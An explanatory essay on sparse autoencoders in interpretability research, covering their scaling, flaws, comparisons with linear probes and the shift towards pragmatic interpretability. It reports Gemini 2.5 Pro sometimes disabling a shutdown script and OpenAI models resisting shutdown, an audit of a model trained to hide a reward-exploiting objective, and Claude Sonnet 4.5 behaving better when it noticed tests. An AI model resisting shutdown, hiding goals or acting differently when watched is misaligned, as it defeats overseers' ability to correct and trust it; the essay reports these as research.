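In October 2023, Anthropic split a layer of 512 neurons in a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, most of which people could interpret. In May 2024, it trained SAEs with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet, one of its commercial models. One feature responded to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in pictures, and when researchers amplified it, the model described itself as the bridge. Other features responded to deception, flattery and insecure code. In June, OpenAI trained an SAE with 16 million features on GPT-4. Google DeepMind then released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 SAEs, with over 30 million features in total, for its Gemma 2 models.

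DeepMind's team hoped sparse autoencoders would provide an interpretable version of any activation, which would have made most other interpretability work much easier. Anthropic was at least as ambitious. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, set a goal in his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability* that interpretability should reliably detect most problems in models by 2027.

Scaling up also exposed problems. OpenAI reported that replacing GPT-4's activations with the SAE's reconstruction made the model perform like one trained with about a tenth of the compute, so the SAE had evidently missed something important. Redwood's causal scrubbing had exposed similar gaps in earlier explanations. In Anthropic's largest dictionary, about 65% of the features never activated.

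*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues, describes several other faults. One is absorption, in which a feature for words starting with "s" stays off for the word "short" because a more specific "short" feature fires in its place. The penalty encourages this because it is lower when one feature does the work of two. If the two directions are at right angles and both have strength 1, the penalty is 1 + 1 = 2 for two features, but only √2, or about 1.41, for a single feature pointing between them that gives the same reconstruction. Anyone who used the general feature as a detector would miss these cases without knowing it.

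The features an SAE finds also depend on the size of its dictionary and its random starting point. A feature for "bank" in a small SAE may split into "investment bank" and "river bank" in a larger one. Two SAEs that differ only in their starting point often share fewer than half their features. These differences make it hard to argue that SAEs find the network's true concepts, though they could still be useful without doing so.

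### DeepMind's test

In March 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reasoned that if SAEs were going to help with ambitious goals such as detecting deception, they should already make it possible to do something that was hard without them. They tested SAEs on recognising when a user wants help with something harmful, even if the request includes a jailbreak, a piece of text meant to trick the model into complying.

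Researchers expected probes that use SAE features to do better than ordinary linear probes on unfamiliar data. An ordinary linear probe uses thousands of activations, so it can pick up accidental differences between the harmful and harmless examples. A probe that uses only a few meaningful features should be less able to do so.

The team used 4,046 training examples, 1,014 validation examples of the same kind, and 3,850 out-of-distribution examples, which came from other sources and used jailbreaks absent from training. They also made some harmless requests look harmful. For example, they asked the model to count the words in a dangerous-sounding text in the training set, and to repeat such a text in capital letters in the out-of-distribution set. They took activations from layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B.

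The results were the opposite of what they had predicted:

- **Ordinary linear probes** were nearly perfect. They scored 1.0 on the training and validation data and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar data. The score is the chance that the probe ranks a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one.
- **Probes on a single SAE feature** could not even fit the training data.
- **Probes on about 20 features** fitted the training data and did well on similar examples, but were distinctly worse on the unfamiliar data.

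Smith and colleagues suspected the comparison was unfair, because they had trained the original SAEs on general text rather than conversations. Further training on chat data closed only about half the gap. They also trained ordinary linear probes on the SAEs' reconstructions of the activations. On familiar data these probes did almost as well as probes on the real activations, but on unfamiliar data they scored 0.048 lower, or 0.039 lower after the chat training. The SAEs had therefore discarded some information that the probes needed on unfamiliar data.

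It is less clear why the SAE probes did worse. Harmful intent may not be a simple combination of a few concepts, or the SAEs may have learned the right concepts badly or missed some. They may also represent misleading patterns as neatly as meaningful ones, in which case using fewer features does not protect against the misleading ones. Smith and colleagues said that in hindsight they were unsure whether even an ideal SAE should beat a linear probe on this task. The baseline score of 0.999 also left no room for noticeable improvement. However, the team would have been encouraged if the SAE probes had come close to the baseline while working differently.

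The team stopped giving priority to fundamental SAE research and suggested that the field had invested too much in it. They did not call SAEs useless and said that these results alone would not have changed their plans, but they were worried because other groups had reached similar conclusions on different tasks.

The experiment also produced a useful by-product, which is that linear probes are cheap and accurate enough to help monitor today's models for misuse.

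### Other comparisons with baselines

*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels et al., 2025) tested SAE probes under four difficult conditions: few examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. SAE probes won on some individual datasets. But researchers can always try several other kinds of probe and use whichever looks best, and adding SAE probes to that set did not consistently improve the results.

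Some apparent successes of SAEs disappeared when researchers improved the baseline. In a study of biology-related misuse, Anthropic found a slight advantage for SAE probes that used each feature's highest activation anywhere in the prompt. Kantamneni and colleagues later found that such probes did not systematically beat ordinary probes that could also use the whole prompt.

SAEs have done worse at activation steering. On AxBench, a 2025 benchmark by Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues at Stanford, plain prompting beat every other method and SAEs were not competitive. SAE results later improved considerably when researchers chose features by their effect on the output instead of by the texts that activate them. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a review of 138 studies, discusses a test of making a model answer in a chosen language.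 Directions computed directly from the activations scored 84.5, and those computed from SAE features scored 42.3. The two methods used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap.

Researchers working on unlearning try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model without harming its other abilities. In 2024, Eoin Farrell and colleagues tried to remove biology knowledge by suppressing the relevant SAE features. Setting the features to zero had little effect. Setting several to negative values worked, but the side effects were at least as bad as those of an existing method. Newer methods suppress features only when a prompt seems to require it, or use the features to decide how to change the model's weights. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a fair comparison of these methods would have to target the same knowledge, use the same tests of what the model should retain, and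 make the same attempts to get the model to relearn what it lost.

### Random dictionaries

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) criticized the scores that had made SAEs look successful. It first tested SAEs on artificial activations with 100 dimensions, built from 3,200 known features, about 20 of which were active at a time. When some features were much more common than others, as in real data, all four SAE designs explained about 71% of the variance. But three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them common ones. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

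When every feature was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% of them, but Korznikov and colleagues had given it the correct number of active features, which nobody knows for a real model. In another artificial test, described by Lamsiyah and colleagues, TopK's recovery fell from 98.4% to 23.4% when it kept 50 features instead of 20.

For real language models, Korznikov and colleagues compared trained SAEs with versions in which part of the SAE stayed random. In the most successful version, the dictionary directions could move during training but had to keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with their random starting points. This version scored 0.87 for interpretability and 0.73 for causal editing, compared with 0.90 and 0.72 for fully trained SAEs. The causal editing test measures whether changing features can make a model place Paris in Japan, for example, while still answering that people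 in Paris speak French.

These figures don't quite show that random features are as good as learned ones. A direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to some useful direction, far above the 0.02 expected by chance. Versions with a completely fixed part did worse on most tests:

| Test | Fully trained | Directions kept near random | Directions fixed at random | Encoder fixed at random |
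|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of variance explained | 0.85 | 0.79 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| Causal editing | 0.72 | 0.73 | 0.57–0.62 | 0.63 |

Training therefore helps somewhat, but even the fixed versions did better than one would expect of random parts. In one test of how well single features match concepts such as a text's topic, the SAE with fixed directions and the trained one both scored 0.70, where guessing scores 0.50. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match almost any concept by luck. Korznikov and colleagues concluded that the usual scores cannot show that an SAE has found meaningful features, and stressed that they were criticising the tests, not judging SAEs. Their findings still remove much of the evidence that people had cited in favour of SAEs.

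### Finding what nobody was looking for

Most of these comparisons favour the baselines in one respect. Researchers can train a probe only if they already know what they want to detect and have labelled examples of it, but they can train an SAE without either. In 2025 Kenny Peng and colleagues argued that researchers should therefore use SAEs to discover unknown concepts rather than to act on known ones. Lamsiyah and colleagues give similar advice.

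When Smith and colleagues at DeepMind tested SAEs, one of the features that best separated harmful from harmless prompts in an early version of the data seemed to respond to question marks. They found that only the harmless set contained questions. Removing this and other accidental differences also helped the linear probes that went on to beat the SAEs, so they acknowledged that their results understate the value of SAEs. But Kantamneni and colleagues found similar flaws in datasets by looking at the texts that most strongly activated an ordinary probe.

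SAEs have also helped researchers make discoveries about models. One study found features that track whether a model can recall facts about the person or thing being discussed. These features affect whether the model answers or responds that it doesn't know. The researchers had not been looking for features related to declining to answer.

The best-known test of this kind was an audit that Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic organised in March 2025. They trained a model with the hidden objective of exploiting known flaws in the reward models used for RLHF, then asked four teams to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams succeeded, using SAEs, searches of the training data and carefully chosen prompts. The fourth team failed, but it could only talk to the model, without access to its activations or training data.

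This is good evidence that such access helps an audit, but it doesn't isolate the contribution of SAEs. The teams also had the advantage that the training data contained documents openly describing the flaws. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025), some solutions therefore amounted to a sophisticated text search. Such documents might not exist for a model that developed a hidden goal by itself.

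Anthropic has used SAEs in its system cards, the safety reports that accompany new models. When it tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, the rate of misbehaviour on its existing tests fell to 0%, apparently because the model had become much better at noticing when it was being tested. Anthropic compared SAE features before and after training, which helped to explain the change, as some of the features that had grown most responded to fake or suspicious content. But a much simpler tool, a steering vector made from a single pair of contrasting prompts, was the most effective at suppressing this awareness. With it, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved about 8% of the time. The vector might in principle have caused some of the misbehaviour instead of revealing it, though DeepMind's team doubted that it had.

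### From features to computations

An ordinary SAE describes the activations at one point in a network but not how the network computes them. Transcoders address this by predicting a component's output from its input through a small number of active features. In later research, Anthropic developed cross-layer transcoders, which let features at one layer contribute to the output of every later layer, so researchers can trace how one feature influences another. In 2025 the company used them to show that Claude 3.5 Haiku often picks a rhyming word before writing the line of verse that ends with it.

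The explanations are still very incomplete. When researchers replaced the relevant components of an 18-layer model with a transcoder's reconstructions, the new model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of prompts. Researchers can reproduce the original model exactly for a single prompt, but only by adding the reconstruction error back in and copying the original's attention patterns. Barez and colleagues recommend checking how faithful such a reconstruction is on the particular model and task before trusting it. That seems especially important for safety, because an explanation this incomplete could easily omit the dangerous part of a model's behavior.

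### DeepMind's change of strategy

In December 2025, DeepMind's team announced that it had given up on fully reverse-engineering neural networks. It now starts from a problem that matters for the safety of future AI, picks a measurable proxy task on today's models, and tries the simplest methods first. It considers complicated methods, including SAEs, justified only if they succeed where simple ones fail.

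The Google DeepMind team presented its work on SAEs as a cautionary example. For much of 2024, it tried to reduce reconstruction error at a given level of sparsity. It now calls this a significant tactical error, because nobody knew how low reconstruction error had to be or what people could do if it were lower. In the first six months after Anthropic's 2023 paper, the team learned little about whether SAEs could deliver what it had hoped for. It learned much more later from working on practical tasks.

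A study of Gemini 2.5 Pro illustrates the new approach. Gemini was solving a series of mathematics problems when it learned that it would be shut down before it could finish, and it sometimes disabled the shutdown script. The researchers read its written reasoning and saw that it was confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated that shutdown came first, it always complied. The investigation needed no tools for looking inside the model. (Some OpenAI coding models later resisted shutdown occasionally even with the clearer instruction.)

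The objection that major discoveries rarely have a stated use beforehand applies to this strategy too. DeepMind's team accepted that some researchers should follow their curiosity, but thought too many already did, and suggested reviewing exploratory work after about two weeks. Other critics worry about how much the strategy can achieve. *What is the alignment macro-strategy into which pragmatic interpretability fits?* argues that a full understanding of a model might guarantee that it reports its beliefs honestly, or let people give it a new goal, and that better tools for particular tasks offer nothing comparable. Defenders answer that many modest improvements can add up to a large reduction in risk.

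*The pragmatic interpretability trap* objects to the role of baselines. Interpretability researchers do the extra work of looking inside a model, then compete against methods that skip it. The work that scores best on the chosen measure survives, and it may not be the work that explains the most. DeepMind's team had a partial answer, which is that a task can also test understanding. For instance, researchers could use their explanation to predict the smallest change to a prompt that would stop a model from deceiving people. But this works only for understanding that can be tested on today's models, so the objection still has some force.

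Leo Gao, who led OpenAI's work on SAEs for GPT-4, argued for the ambitious goal in the same month. He said that partial understanding cannot rule out hidden failures in more capable systems. He also wanted measurable progress, but judged by how faithfully an explanation captures a network's computation. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* argues that each camp is right about something important and misses something else. The two camps may disagree less than it seems, because DeepMind's team would welcome a complicated method that demonstrably worked and did not want ambitious research to stop. The team also released Gemma Scope 2, which includes SAEs for the Gemma 3 models, later that month.

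### SAEs in late 2026

Barez and colleagues still describe SAEs as a standard tool for extracting features, but they recommend treating an SAE's dictionary as one workable approximation among several, not as the network's real concepts. Before relying on a feature, they say, researchers should check that removing it changes the behaviour it supposedly explains, that activating it produces that behaviour, and that it has few other effects. They suggest that researchers who have already identified a concept consider a probe or another supervised method instead.

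Some researchers now try to make networks easier to interpret from the start, by training models with sparse weights or activations, or by adjusting a model and its SAE together so that the features overlap less. These methods might eventually give the ambitious goal a firmer basis, but developers would have to apply them to their largest models, and DeepMind's team saw no sign in 2025 that they would become efficient enough for that. Other researchers train language models to describe activations in plain English, which also may not be worth the effort for some purposes. In a 2026 test described by Barez and colleagues, AI agents tried to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions, and tools for reading its activations gave them no advantage over reading the transcripts.
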